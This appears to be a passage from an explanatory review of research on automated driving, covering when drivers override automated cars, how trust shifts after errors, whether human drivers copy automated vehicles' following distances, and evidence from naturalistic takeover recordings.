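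Drivers do much better when the car prompts them to take over. In a second test-track experiment in *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), the automation issued a takeover request shortly before a hazard came into view. Every driver resumed control, nobody crashed, and they handled the hazard about as well as they did after driving manually. Drivers could tell from the request that the car would not deal with what came next, which the 21 drivers in the earlier experiments had failed to work out. However, no automated spell lasted longer than about 15 minutes, and a car can only issue such a request if it can detect that it has reached its limits.

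### Sudden manoeuvres that were right

A driver who has learned not to wait for the car may interrupt it when it is responding correctly. Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, tested this with a Level 3 car that braked or swerved to avoid a cardboard box. They had found no published research on how drivers respond to such evasive manoeuvres.

Their 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, first spent about two hours on public roads in a modified Ford Edge, which a person in the back seat controlled for most of the route. They then moved to a test track, where, at about 45 mph, the vehicle ahead either braked or swerved and the test car did the opposite, which exposed the box. The manoeuvre was firm but well short of an emergency stop, at about 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity).

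Of the 34 participants with usable video, two overrode the car, one while it was braking and one while it was swerving. Another nine reached for the wheel but did not take over. Just before the manoeuvre began, 22 of the 34 were looking towards the road, so inattention does not explain why so few intervened. Both overrides were safe. One driver steered round the box, and the other let the car finish changing lanes before steering.

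Britten and colleagues infer that most participants trusted the car after only a couple of hours, but they did not ask participants about trust, and there are other explanations. The box was in plain view, so the reason for the manoeuvre quickly became obvious. Participants knew that a researcher in the back seat had a second set of controls. When they reached the test track, they also heard that the extra laps would let them experience everything the car could do, which made a strange manoeuvre less surprising.

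Simulator studies that Britten and colleagues cite found much more resistance. In one, drivers overrode critical braking in 15.7% to 25.5% of cases. In another, more than half intervened when the automation performed a manoeuvre meant to bring the vehicle to a safe state. The critical braking began when the car was less than a third of a second behind another vehicle, whereas Britten and colleagues' car was about 1.5 seconds from the box. Drivers may be more willing to accept an unexpected manoeuvre if they have time to see the reason for it. Chance may also explain part of the difference between the studies, because two overrides among 34 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%.

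### What a decision is worth to the driver

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, weighted decisions by how much people cared about the outcome. A simple count of overrides would give a needless detour the same weight as a collision. They first gave 315 people in China a questionnaire that asked them to imagine a car advising them whether to avoid a vehicle that might be coming from a blind spot at a junction, whether to overtake a slow car, and which of two routes to take.

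Participants rated what they stood to gain or lose from each combination of suggestion and decision, on a scale from −10 to 10, assuming the car was always right. The average ratings for the junction were as follows.

| Driver's decision | Car suggests avoiding | Car suggests not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Do not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

A real system is sometimes wrong, so Zhang and colleagues weight the ratings by its accuracy, *p*. If it is wrong, the driver's decision has the value it would have had under the opposite suggestion. The value of a decision is therefore

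*p* × (rating under the suggestion the car made) + (1 − *p*) × (rating of the same decision under the opposite suggestion).

Actual Achieved Gain is the sum of these values for the decisions a driver made. Optimal Perceived Gain is the highest total the driver could have reached by deciding differently, so subtracting the first from the second gives how far the driver fell short.

Suppose a car that is right 90% of the time indicates that there is no need to avoid anything. Following it is worth 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96), or about 2.10. Avoiding anyway is worth 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57, or about 0.78, so the driver should follow. If the car is right only 60% of the time, following is worth 0.08 and avoiding is worth 2.38, so the driver should override.

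By these ratings, a driver should accept an all-clear only from a car that is right at least 79% of the time, but should heed a warning from one that is right more than 21% of the time. The thresholds differ because one kind of mistake is worse than the other, as in the invented swerving example, but here the values come from a survey.

Some ratings are harder to interpret. Participants rated overtaking against the car's advice 0.55 on average and staying behind against its advice −2.74, even though the questionnaire warned that overtaking against advice could cause an accident. They may have resented losing time or had trouble imagining the situation from a written description.

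### Decisions with and without enough time

Zhang and colleagues then tested 54 people on a driving simulation with a computer monitor and keyboard. The car announced its accuracy as 60%, 90% or 99%, drove for a while, and then made a suggestion. The picture froze until the participant pressed a key to accept or reject the suggestion. Participants took 3.5 seconds on average to decide, and their Actual Achieved Gain was only 15.4% below the optimum.

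Participants followed more suggestions as the car's stated accuracy rose. Based on the survey ratings, the best policy in all three situations was to follow every suggestion from a car that was right 90% or 99% of the time, but participants followed such cars less often than the cars were right. Some said they had worked out how often to accept suggestions, which resembles a habit psychologists call probability matching. A person who knows that a source is right nine times out of ten follows it about nine times out of ten, even though following it every time would work better if they can't spot the errors.

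This is a mild form of resistance, and it appeared even though Zhang and colleagues never showed participants whether a decision had led to a collision. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation, that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err, therefore cannot account for this resistance.

In the next experiment, another 54 people had 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to respond to a car described as 90% accurate. The gap between actual and optimal gain was 24.4% at 2.5 seconds, 38.4% at 1.5 seconds and 48.8% at 0.5 seconds. Participants under time pressure followed the car more in the junction task, but in the other two tasks they chose the cautious option more often. One participant described pressing whatever they heard.

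Hurry can therefore push people towards either kind of mistake, depending on what the car suggests. The size of the effect is less clear. Zhang and colleagues told participants that the car was 90% accurate, but arranged the trials in pairs so that each suggestion was correct once and wrong once. The gain measure used the stated accuracy, so a participant could score well by following a car that was wrong in half of the trials.

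Zhang and colleagues calculated the scores from the average ratings in the survey, so a cautious participant who rejected an all-clear might have lost points despite acting sensibly by their own values. Also, pressing a key in response to a spoken suggestion is easier than overriding a car that is already swerving.

Finally, the researchers used the measure to decide when to sound an alarm before a suggestion. Eight people achieved 79.0% of the optimal gain when alarms sounded only where earlier participants had chosen badly, compared with 40.5% when an alarm came before every suggestion and 29.0% with no alarms. But they made the correct choice only 4.3% more often with selective alarms than with constant ones, and each person had just 12 trials under each arrangement.

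### Trust after an error

How much trust people lose after a surprise depends on what they think caused it. Luo, Chu and Yang (2020), in *Trust Dynamics in Human-AV (Automated Vehicle) Interaction*, took 16 people on four simulated rides through a city. At some intersections the car could not follow its planned route. Half of these failures came from sensor errors, and the rest from traffic jams or road blocks. A message explained the cause each time, and participants rated their trust on a slider after every intersection.

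When the car went the way it had planned, trust rose by 3.31 points on average. It fell by 11.35 points after a sensor error, but by only 0.91 after a jam or a road block. On these averages, one sensor error offset the trust gained at more than three uneventful intersections. Participants also lost more trust when the failure led to a longer detour. Luo and colleagues call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result even when chance determined that result.

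The participants were passengers who could not override the car, so the experiment measured changes in trust but not how drivers would act on them. The participants also had a reliable explanation of each failure, which the driver of the drifting pickup lacks. Without one, a driver may mistake a useful manoeuvre for a fault and lose as much trust as after a real error.

Luo and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could protect trust by presenting errors as external, for example by blaming bad weather for a sensor failure. This could make drivers' trust less well calibrated. A sensor that fails in heavy rain will probably fail in the next storm too, and a driver who blames the failure on bad luck will be less ready for it. Separate trials have tested whether explanations help drivers tell faults from hazards.

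### Preferring a style one mistakes for one's own

A driver may override a car simply because it does something they would not have done. Drivers can judge what they would have done only as well as they know their own driving, and experiments suggest that many people know it poorly.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), Basu, Yang and colleagues recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. The students returned later as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles: defensive, aggressive, copied from their own driving, and copied from another participant's. Basu and colleagues changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that students would not recognize their own driving.

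In each of the four driving tasks, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. Overall, they chose a more defensive style than the one they actually drove. One student, riding in a car that copied their own driving, said it had left more room than they would have.

The preference for caution was statistically significant in only two of the four tasks. In one task, the students had driven so defensively that, on average, they chose something more aggressive than their own driving. The main statistical test also pooled repeated choices by the same 15 people, so it had less independent information than if each choice had come from a different person.

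A later study with better equipment had similar results. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a high-fidelity simulator and focused on how the car positioned itself on rural roads. Ten of the 42 participants had to stop because of motion sickness. The remaining 32 tended to prefer a more passive style, and the results did not support the idea that people want a car to imitate their own driving.

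These studies measured comfort and preference, not overrides. But they suggest that drivers who reject a manoeuvre as unlike their own may be wrong about how they drive. An owner might brake because the car seems too close, even though it left exactly the gap the owner normally leaves, and might find a longer gap natural and believe they would have left the same one.

### Danger, exposure and the rate of errors

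Participants in these experiments had little to fear from trusting the car. The obstacles on the Gothenburg track were a bag and an inflatable car, and Zhang and colleagues' participants could consider a possible collision while the picture stood still. The low risk may have made people more willing to let the car continue. It may also have made them more willing to brake, because a sudden stop in Andersen and colleagues' simulator could not injure anyone. These effects would change the override rate in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from a simulator which is stronger. Even simple reactions differ between simulators and roads. In a comparison cited by Britten and colleagues, drivers responded faster to takeover requests in real traffic.

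Pipkorn and colleagues point out that researchers can hardly make such tests more realistic without exposing people to the risk of a crash. Crash investigations record what happened when the danger was real, but the drivers in them were not a random sample.

The experiments were also short. Andersen and colleagues' participants rode for two minutes and the Gothenburg drivers for half an hour, while Britten and colleagues' whole session took about three hours. Owners of such cars may use them for years, and a single session cannot show whether they will grow complacent or learn which of the car's behaviors they can safely ignore.

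The error rate, which mattered so much in the swerving example, is the hardest condition to reproduce because the researchers set it themselves. Luo and colleagues' car failed to follow its plan at 15% or 40% of intersections, depending on the ride. Zhang and colleagues' least accurate car was wrong 40% of the time. Errors this frequent gave participants reason to be suspicious, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would treat a car that had performed well for months.

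Even in the Gothenburg experiments, which gave drivers a long spell without trouble, drivers travelled no more than 35 kilometres before meeting an obstacle that the car could not handle. An owner who met such obstacles that often would probably soon stop expecting the car to brake.

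## Experiments and traffic recordings: whether human drivers copy automated cars

Human drivers may pick up the habits of the automated cars around them. If they do, engineers who decide how much room an automated car leaves are also changing how other people drive.

Most researchers have looked for copying in time headway, the time between a car and the one ahead. At 100 km/h, one second of headway is about 28 metres of road. Drivers who copy automated cars should shorten or lengthen their gaps to match those cars. If they close up whether the automated cars leave short gaps or long ones, something other than copying is responsible. If they have learned a new habit, they should keep it after the automated cars are gone.

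### Driving among cars that leave short gaps

In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (2014), Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues asked 30 people to follow a vehicle along a simulated motorway. In some drives, the surrounding traffic included platoons, strings of automated vehicles travelling together. Vehicles in a platoon kept a headway of 0.3 or 1.4 seconds, about 8 or 39 metres at 100 km/h.

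Drivers followed the vehicle ahead more closely when they were next to the tighter platoons, both on average and at their closest. They also spent more time at headways below one second, which Gouy and colleagues use as a safety threshold. This is consistent with copying, but the influence of one kind of platoon did not carry over to the drive next to the other kind. An ordinary gap may simply look large beside an eight-metre one, but only while the platoon is there.

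*Social contagion when driving among automated vehicles* (2022), by De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij of the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, tested whether the effect grows with the number of automated cars. People drove the same simulated route three times, with automated cars making up none, half or all of the surrounding traffic, in random order. The automated cars kept a headway of 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the simulated human drivers, and held their speed more steadily. They reacted to a green light within 0.1 seconds, while the human-driven cars took 1.6 seconds. The researchers randomized the cars' colours so that colour did not reveal which ones were automated.

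As the share of automated cars rose, participants left shorter headways and drove faster, although their average speed stayed below the limit. Their speed also varied less when all the other cars were automated than when none were. At traffic lights, they pressed the accelerator sooner when the cars in the next lane were automated. The working paper reports which differences were statistically significant but not their size in seconds, so the effect on headway could be large or trivial.

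The quicker starts are weak evidence of copying. A driver waiting at a red light may take movement in the next lane as a sign that the light has changed, and the automated cars started moving a second and a half earlier. Copying may not explain the shorter headways either. De Zwart and colleagues suggest that the automated cars' constant speed helped participants keep their own speed constant, and a car that rarely changes speed is easier to follow closely.

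The final sample was also small, because simulator sickness stopped 15 of the 32 participants from finishing. The journal version, *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023), still recommends adding this kind of contagion to traffic forecasting models.

### Driving among cars that leave long gaps

In both of these experiments, the automated cars that seemed to influence people left very short gaps. The results therefore don't show whether drivers copied those cars or just tend to follow more closely when automated cars are around. Cautious automated cars offer a better test, because copying them would mean leaving longer gaps.

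*Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator experiment by Stange and colleagues in which automated cars kept at least 2.75 seconds of headway and human-driven cars at least 1.2 seconds. As the share of automated cars rose from zero to 75%, participants' average headway fell. It would have risen if participants had copied the automated cars.

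*Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* (Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, 2022) found that the direction of the change depended on where people were driving. The 18 participants drove on a simulated three-lane motorway, either joining it from a slip road or starting on the main carriageway. The other cars were either all automated or all human-driven, and participants could tell which from the cars' colour. The automated cars had a target headway of 1.6 seconds, compared with about 1.0 for the human-driven ones.

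Among automated cars, participants who joined from the slip road left an average headway of 1.3 seconds instead of 2.3. On the main carriageway they left 3.5 seconds instead of 3.0. In both cases, some individuals lengthened their headways and others shortened them.

Aramrattana and colleagues report a statistically significant change in headway in 34 of 36 comparisons between drives by the same person. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each comparison uses many successive moments from each drive, and successive moments are much alike. Almost any two drives by the same person might therefore show a significant difference on such a test.

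Walter's *Automatic cars as role models for human drivers?* reports the most direct test of imitation. Participants waited at a stop sign in a simulated city while ten cars crossed in front of them, then drove on while the simulator recorded the distances they kept. The 15 scenarios varied whether the ten cars were automated and whether they left small, optimal or large gaps, according to Walter and Vollrath's *Can the Behaviour of Automated Vehicles Serve as a Role Model*. The researchers based the design on social learning theory.

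Participants left longer gaps after watching cars that left very long ones, which is consistent with imitation, but also after watching cars that left very short ones. Seeing ten cars pass almost bumper to bumper may have served as a warning. Walter's conference abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the distances, so the result deserves less weight than its design would otherwise justify.

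| Setting | Gaps left by the other cars | Change in drivers' own gaps | Direction that copying predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, next to platoons | Short (0.3 s, against 1.4 s) | Shorter | Yes |
| Route with a growing share of automated cars | Short (0.5 s, against 1.1 s) | Shorter | Yes |
| Stop sign, watching ten cars | Very short | Longer | No |
| Stop sign, watching ten cars | Very long | Longer | Yes |
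| Growing share of cautious automated cars | Long (2.75 s, against 1.2 s) | Shorter | No |
| Motorway, joining from a slip road | Long (1.6 s, against 1.0 s) | 1.0 s shorter | No |
| Motorway, main carriageway | Long (1.6 s, against 1.0 s) | 0.5 s longer | Yes |

Headways can also shrink without drivers copying automated cars. Saljoqi and colleagues recorded how 160 people drove in a simulator, built a computer model of human drivers from the recordings, and ran it in traffic with different shares of automated cars. The modelled drivers' average headway fell as automated cars became more common, whether the automated cars kept a one-second or a three-second headway. The modelled drivers follow set rules and do not learn habits from other cars, so their headways changed because the traffic around them did. The same could happen to real drivers.

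### Headways behind real automated cars

On real roads, researchers calculate headway from recordings of each vehicle's position and speed. They divide the distance between two vehicles by the speed of the one behind, so a driver travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind another car, has a headway of two seconds. They compare the headways of drivers who happen to be behind an automated car with those of drivers behind human-driven cars.

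In *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, Zhang, Masoud and Masoud used recordings from 23 automated cars belonging to the ride-hailing company Lyft. The cars drove a fixed route in Palo Alto, California, between October 2019 and March 2020, and their sensors tracked the vehicles around them. For drivers following human-driven cars, the researchers used the same recordings and a US government dataset from 2005 and 2006.

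The median headway was 1.38 seconds behind automated cars and 2.48 seconds behind human drivers. Headways also varied less behind automated cars. The 1.1-second difference is large, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

Only about 1% of the roughly 537,000 data points came from drivers behind automated cars, all in the right-hand lane of urban roads. The comparison data included freeways and other lanes. The statistical model accounted for road type, lane, time of day and data source, but the researchers cut the sample to 25 data points for each combination of these factors to balance the groups.

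The paper also gives mean headways of 0.41 and 0.85 seconds, which cannot be right if the medians are correct. Half of the headways behind automated cars were at least 1.38 seconds, so their mean must be at least 0.69 seconds. The means may be mislabelled.

The researchers also had to guess when drivers realized that the car ahead was automated. They looked for a change in headway that did not come half a second to a second after the automated car changed speed, treated it as the moment of recognition, and discarded the data before it. Where they found no such change, they assumed that the driver had recognized the car from the start by its conspicuous sensors. They did not ask the drivers, who might have dropped back for another reason, such as a pedestrian or a phone call.

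Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, used the Lyft recordings to test three explanations for shorter headways that do not require drivers to treat automated cars differently:

- The recordings may have caught drivers in different situations. If those behind automated cars were more often cruising, and those behind people more often pulling away from a junction, their headways would differ anyway.
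- Human drivers differ from one another and vary their own driving, while automated cars from one fleet drive much alike. A more predictable leader allows a steadier gap.
- Automated cars may have a typical way of speeding up or slowing down that brings the car behind closer. For example, a follower who accelerates normally will close up on a leader that accelerates gently.

The researchers divided the data to compare similar situations, and also simulated cars following one another. A simulation can keep the follower's rules the same while the leader changes, so any difference in headway must come from the leader. All three explanations accounted for part of the reduction. Drivers may also have changed their behaviour, but the 1.1-second difference cannot be used to measure how much.

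Nobody assigned these drivers to follow automated cars, either. Drivers who felt uneasy behind one could change lanes, which would leave the more relaxed drivers in the recordings. Saljoqi and colleagues cite a study of Waymo's recordings that also found shorter headways behind automated cars, and it may have the same problem.

A real change in behaviour may still not be copying. For example, a driver may respond to an automated car that leaves a long gap ahead by following it closely, which is the opposite of what the automated car does.

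### What drivers believe about the other car

Drivers may follow an automated car closely because it moves differently or because they expect it to be safe. Researchers can separate these two reasons by changing what drivers believe about the car while keeping its behaviour the same.

TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) describes a simulator trial with 60 people. TRL, a British transport research organisation, first gave them an information sheet saying that automated cars avoid risk and obey traffic laws. The automated cars in the simulator had sensors on their roofs, but TRL had programmed them to drive exactly like the other cars.

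In one task, participants had to cross a stream of 20 cars. The gaps between the cars grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds, so participants could wait for a larger one. They accepted an average gap of 4.62 seconds when 20% of the cars were automated and 4.42 seconds when 80% were. The gaps they used came in half-second steps, so this difference is equivalent to two in five participants crossing one gap sooner.

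But participants did not accept smaller gaps when pulling out in front of automated cars, which is where the 0.2-second difference should have appeared if they had been counting on those cars to brake. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but TRL ran many tests, and one result of that strength could easily have occurred by chance.

In another task, participants could pull out in front of an approaching car to overtake. They did so in 36 of 240 drives when the approaching car looked automated and in 9 of 120 when it looked human-driven. Four people accounted for nearly half of these manoeuvres, so the higher rate for automated cars may reflect the habits of a few individuals. Most participants said the type of car made no difference to them, and one explained that "it's still the same gap".

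All the cars drove alike, so participants had no distinctive behaviour to copy. The trial tested whether people take advantage of automated cars and found little sign that they do.

Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024), in *In the driver's mind*, reached a similar result with 30 people who had to decide whether to overtake a slow car on a simulated rural road. In half of the trials, participants believed that the experimenter was driving the oncoming car. The experimenter pretended to steer at a disconnected simulator, while a computer program always controlled the car. Across 3,438 decisions, the researchers found no evidence that people overtook more or less often when they thought the car was automated, although individuals differed considerably.

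Mohammad and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which drivers did accept smaller gaps in front of automated cars. In both, the researchers had told participants beforehand how automated cars behave. Studies without such a briefing found no difference. This suggests that people need a reason to treat an automated car differently. However, the TRL trial does not quite fit this pattern, because TRL briefed its participants and still found no difference.

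*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* describes a field test in the Netherlands that varied what drivers were told about a supposedly automated car. In a controlled environment, 18 people drove and met both an ordinary car and a Wizard-of-Oz car that they believed was automated. They accepted shorter gaps in front of the supposedly automated car and left less headway after overtaking it. Positive information about the car led to closer interactions and more trust.

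A person controlled both cars, so much of the difference presumably came from what the drivers believed. The difference did not extend to every kind of driving. Aramrattana and colleagues summarize an earlier analysis, apparently of the same test, that found no significant difference in how drivers followed the two cars.

The drivers in the field test did not copy the car they thought was automated. A driver who cuts in closely because they are sure an automated car will make room has learned that such cars are cautious, but is taking advantage of that caution rather than driving more cautiously themselves.

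Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, varied both appearance and behaviour. People in a simulator followed a car that looked either automated or human-driven and that drove in either an automated or a human style. The researchers then fitted the results to the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers speed up and slow down behind another vehicle. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, the model gives the minimum gap a driver wants as

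desired gap = jam spacing + speed × safe time headway.

Both the safe time headway and the jam spacing, which is the distance a driver leaves in a stationary queue, were smaller behind automated cars. Smooth driving by the car ahead can't easily explain a smaller gap in a stationary queue, but the jam spacing is a fitted value that also depends on how people drove while moving.

The overall result does not show whether a car's appearance or its driving style mattered more. The useful comparison is between a car that looks automated but drives like a person and one that looks human-driven but drives like a machine. In an earlier field experiment cited by Zhang, Masoud and Masoud, drivers' attitudes towards the technology mattered more than how the automated car drove.

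### Carry-over from a driver's own car

A driver who uses automation experiences its driving style for far longer than someone who passes an automated car on the motorway. Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, tested whether drivers carry that style over into manual driving. They recruited 32 people and analysed data from 28.

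Participants first drove manually behind another car on a simulated urban road. They then alternated between automated and manual driving, in periods of about five minutes each. Every participant experienced automation with a headway of 0.5 seconds and with one of 1.5 seconds. During automation, one group could look around freely, which represented Level 2, while the other played a game on a touchscreen, which represented Level 3.

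Drivers kept an average headway of 3.78 seconds before using the automation and 2.7 seconds afterwards. Headway fell by 1.25 seconds after automation that kept a 0.5-second headway, and by 0.9 seconds after automation that kept a 1.5-second headway.

The size of the change therefore depended partly on the headway drivers had experienced. If they had copied the automation exactly, they would have followed one second closer after the shorter setting than after the longer one. The actual difference was 0.35 seconds, which was barely statistically significant. Even after riding at a headway of 0.5 seconds, drivers left about 2.5 seconds.

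The averages fit partial copying, because in both cases drivers moved a little under 40% of the way from their original headway towards the automation's. But drivers may instead have shortened their headways by about 0.9 seconds as they got used to the simulator, and by a little more after the tighter setting, which would fit the averages just as well.

The experiment cannot rule this out because the first manual drive always came before the automation, and no comparison group drove manually throughout. Louw and colleagues acknowledge that the initial headways were unusually long, perhaps because the drivers were new to the simulator. Research they cite puts typical headways between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds, so even the shortened average was not short by ordinary standards. The 0.35-second difference between the two settings is better evidence of carry-over, because the researchers varied the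 order of the settings.

Drivers who had been playing the game changed as much as those who were free to watch the road. If people learn by observing, the players should have changed less. Louw and colleagues suggest that the players may have glanced at the car ahead or seen it out of the corner of their eye. All the drivers also saw it briefly after the takeover request.

The reduction was larger when the car ahead was still there as the driver took over (1.23 seconds, compared with 0.92 when it had turned off). A driver who takes control half a second behind another car has to fall back deliberately to restore their usual gap, and may not fall back all the way. Louw and colleagues measured headway only once each driver was following steadily, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

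Drivers' own headways shrank most after the 0.5-second setting, even though 84% disagreed that the system had kept a safe distance at that setting. Drivers were also poor judges of whether their own driving had changed. After the 1.5-second setting, their answers tended to be the opposite of what the simulator recorded, and after the 0.5-second setting, their answers were unrelated to the recorded changes.

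Other evidence on carry-over is mixed. Louw and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which drivers kept shorter headways after leaving highly automated driving or a platoon. Of three studies they cite on adaptive cruise control, one found shorter headways, another found that experienced users kept longer headways and drove more slowly, and a third found no change. Their own manual drives lasted about five minutes each, too short to show whether an owner who uses automation every day would keep the habit.

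### Whether drivers copy unusual manoeuvres

These studies measured almost nothing but distance and speed, which drivers constantly adjust to suit the traffic without considering whether another car's decisions are better than their own. Someone who follows a steady car more closely may have noticed only that it seldom brakes. The experiments with short gaps and the difference between Louw and colleagues' two settings are consistent with some copying of headway, but the changes in the opposite direction show that drivers do not simply match the automated cars.

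None of the studies described here tested whether people copy an unusual manoeuvre, such as slowing down for no visible reason or moving over within a lane. Mohammad and colleagues came closest, with trials in which the oncoming car braked for two seconds and then returned to its earlier speed. They thought this might encourage drivers to overtake, but found no evidence that it affected drivers' decisions. Participants had to respond to the braking, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have copied it.

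Ordinary traffic recordings would not show whether drivers copy automated cars either. When an automated car brakes for no apparent reason, the driver behind has to brake too, whether or not they think the car has detected something. To show that drivers have taken up the behaviour, a study would have to record how they drive later, with no automated car in front of them.

An experiment could have participants drive among automated cars that slow down before a bend that hides a junction, then drive that road and others alone. Participants who had only copied the cars would slow down at that bend, while those who had worked out the reason would also slow down before hidden junctions on other roads and keep their speed on bends with a clear view. Drivers who see only where an automated car slows down may not work out why, like the Go players who had only AlphaGo's moves to study.

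## Driving records and interviews: when and why drivers take back control

Drivers who use automation every day encounter its odd decisions on real roads, where a mistake can hurt them and no researcher is there to take over. Recordings from their cars show when they take back control, and in interviews they give the reasons they remember. Neither source directly shows whether the car's decision was right.

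### Planned takeovers

Gershon and colleagues (2021) recorded 14 drivers over 22,108 miles and 5,343 transfers of control, about one every four miles. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) reports that in everyday driving, people start far more of these transfers than the automation does.

Researchers often sort transfers of control by the kind of decision behind them. Drivers make strategic transfers for reasons to do with the trip, such as leaving the motorway. They make manoeuvre transfers to do things like overtake, and control transfers to adjust speed or steering from moment to moment. A driver who takes over to leave at the next exit has not rejected anything the car did. Nordhoff and De Winter cite Gershon and colleagues' study as evidence that drivers take over to carry out manoeuvres the automation cannot manage, such as passing the vehicle in front, rather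 than to escape an immediate risk.

Yang and colleagues examined takeovers by 16 men, eight driving Cadillacs with Super Cruise and eight driving Teslas with Autopilot. Both are Level 2 systems, and nearly all the takeovers happened on freeways and other highways. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to group the takeovers by how the car moved in the ten seconds that followed, then looked at the road and traffic before and after each takeover.

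| What the driver did after taking over | Super Cruise | Autopilot | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little braking or steering | 143 | 324 | Normal motorway speed |
| Braked | 52 | 119 | An exit or slow traffic soon afterwards |
| Accelerated | 12 | 42 | Slow traffic |
| Braked and steered | 7 | 25 | Slow traffic |
| Swerved right | – | 14 | Slow traffic |

Nearly two-thirds of the takeovers were mild. Many drivers who braked after using Super Cruise were probably slowing for something they had seen coming, even though their braking reached about half the acceleration due to gravity, as it might in an emergency. Where an exit followed, it came 14.5 seconds later on average, compared with 30.1 seconds after the mild takeovers. Hard braking after a takeover is therefore poor evidence that the car had made a mistake.

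The takeovers in the last three rows of the table come closer to overrides. The Cadillacs had slowed by an average of 11.5 mph before drivers took over and accelerated, compared with 3.1 mph before the mild takeovers. The drivers may have thought the car had braked too much or was too slow to pick up speed again. The three kinds together account for about 9% of takeovers for Super Cruise and 15% for Autopilot.

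These figures leave out small overrides. Yang and colleagues counted a takeover only if at least ten seconds of automated driving came before it and at least ten seconds of manual driving came after it, so they did not count cases where a driver tapped the accelerator and let the automation carry on.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled a much larger collection that includes more recent cars. It contains 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Factory systems were driving in about two-thirds of the clips, and openpilot, software that owners can add to their cars, was driving in the rest. Most of the recordings come from North America, and many come from volunteers who shared their drives.

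Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers that led straight into a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign, along with any whose context was unclear. This left 6,206 takeovers, or 38% of the total. Many of the excluded takeovers had an obvious purpose, although a driver who takes over to stop at a red light may do so because the car cannot. The researchers also reviewed 749 clips, less than 5% of the collection, that showed a low safety margin, unusual motion or a strong reaction from the driver. If they found most such cases, few takeovers involved an evident danger.

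### Taking over while closing on another vehicle

The most common danger in those 749 clips was the car rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead (43%). In about 30% of these cases, the video showed a vehicle in the car's path that was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or did not match it. These cases are the most likely examples of correct overrides. But Wang and Zhou could not see which vehicle a factory system was following, so these discrepancies do not prove that the system failed to detect the vehicle in the video.

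In one clip, a factory system kept the car's speed nearly constant for most of the approach and slowed it only late, and the driver then braked sharply. Wang and Zhou gave the same data to two standard models of human driving, and both started braking earlier. The driver's intervention looks reasonable, but the car had already begun to slow, and nobody knows whether it would have stopped in time.

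Drivers often came closer to a collision just after taking over than just before. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

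This does not mean that the drivers made matters worse. When a car is closing a gap of *s* metres at *c* metres per second, the time to collision rises only if the car slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than *c*²/*s*. For a car closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 25 metres away, the threshold is 4 metres per second squared, which is hard braking. A driver needs a moment to brake that hard, and the gap shrinks in the meantime. Someone who waits to see whether the car will brake has to allow for that delay as well as their own reaction time.

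Wang and Zhou also tested whether drivers take over when the car responds later than a person would. They first fitted a formula to 822 cases in which the driver went on following the same vehicle after taking over. The formula uses looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming.

When a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 40 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 4 metres per second, looming is 0.10 and the formula gives braking of about 1.3 metres per second squared. If the automation holds its speed for a second, the gap shrinks to 36 metres and looming rises to 0.11. A driver who braked as the formula predicts would have brought looming below 0.10 in that time.

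The researchers calculated this difference for 1,887 approaches, 308 of which ended in a takeover. For each 0.01 by which looming exceeded the formula's prediction, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second rose by about 20%, after allowing for how urgent the approach already was. Drivers therefore seem to judge the car partly by when they would have braked themselves.

Including the difference modestly improved the model's ability to pick out the moments before a takeover, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The benchmark may be too cautious, because the formula describes people who had just taken over, and they may brake earlier than drivers who see no cause for concern. Wang and Zhou counted every switch to manual control as a takeover, so the system, rather than the driver, may have initiated some of the 308.

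### How supervision changes over a month

A driver has to be watching to notice that the car is braking late. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 people for a month as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. None of them had used partial automation before. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

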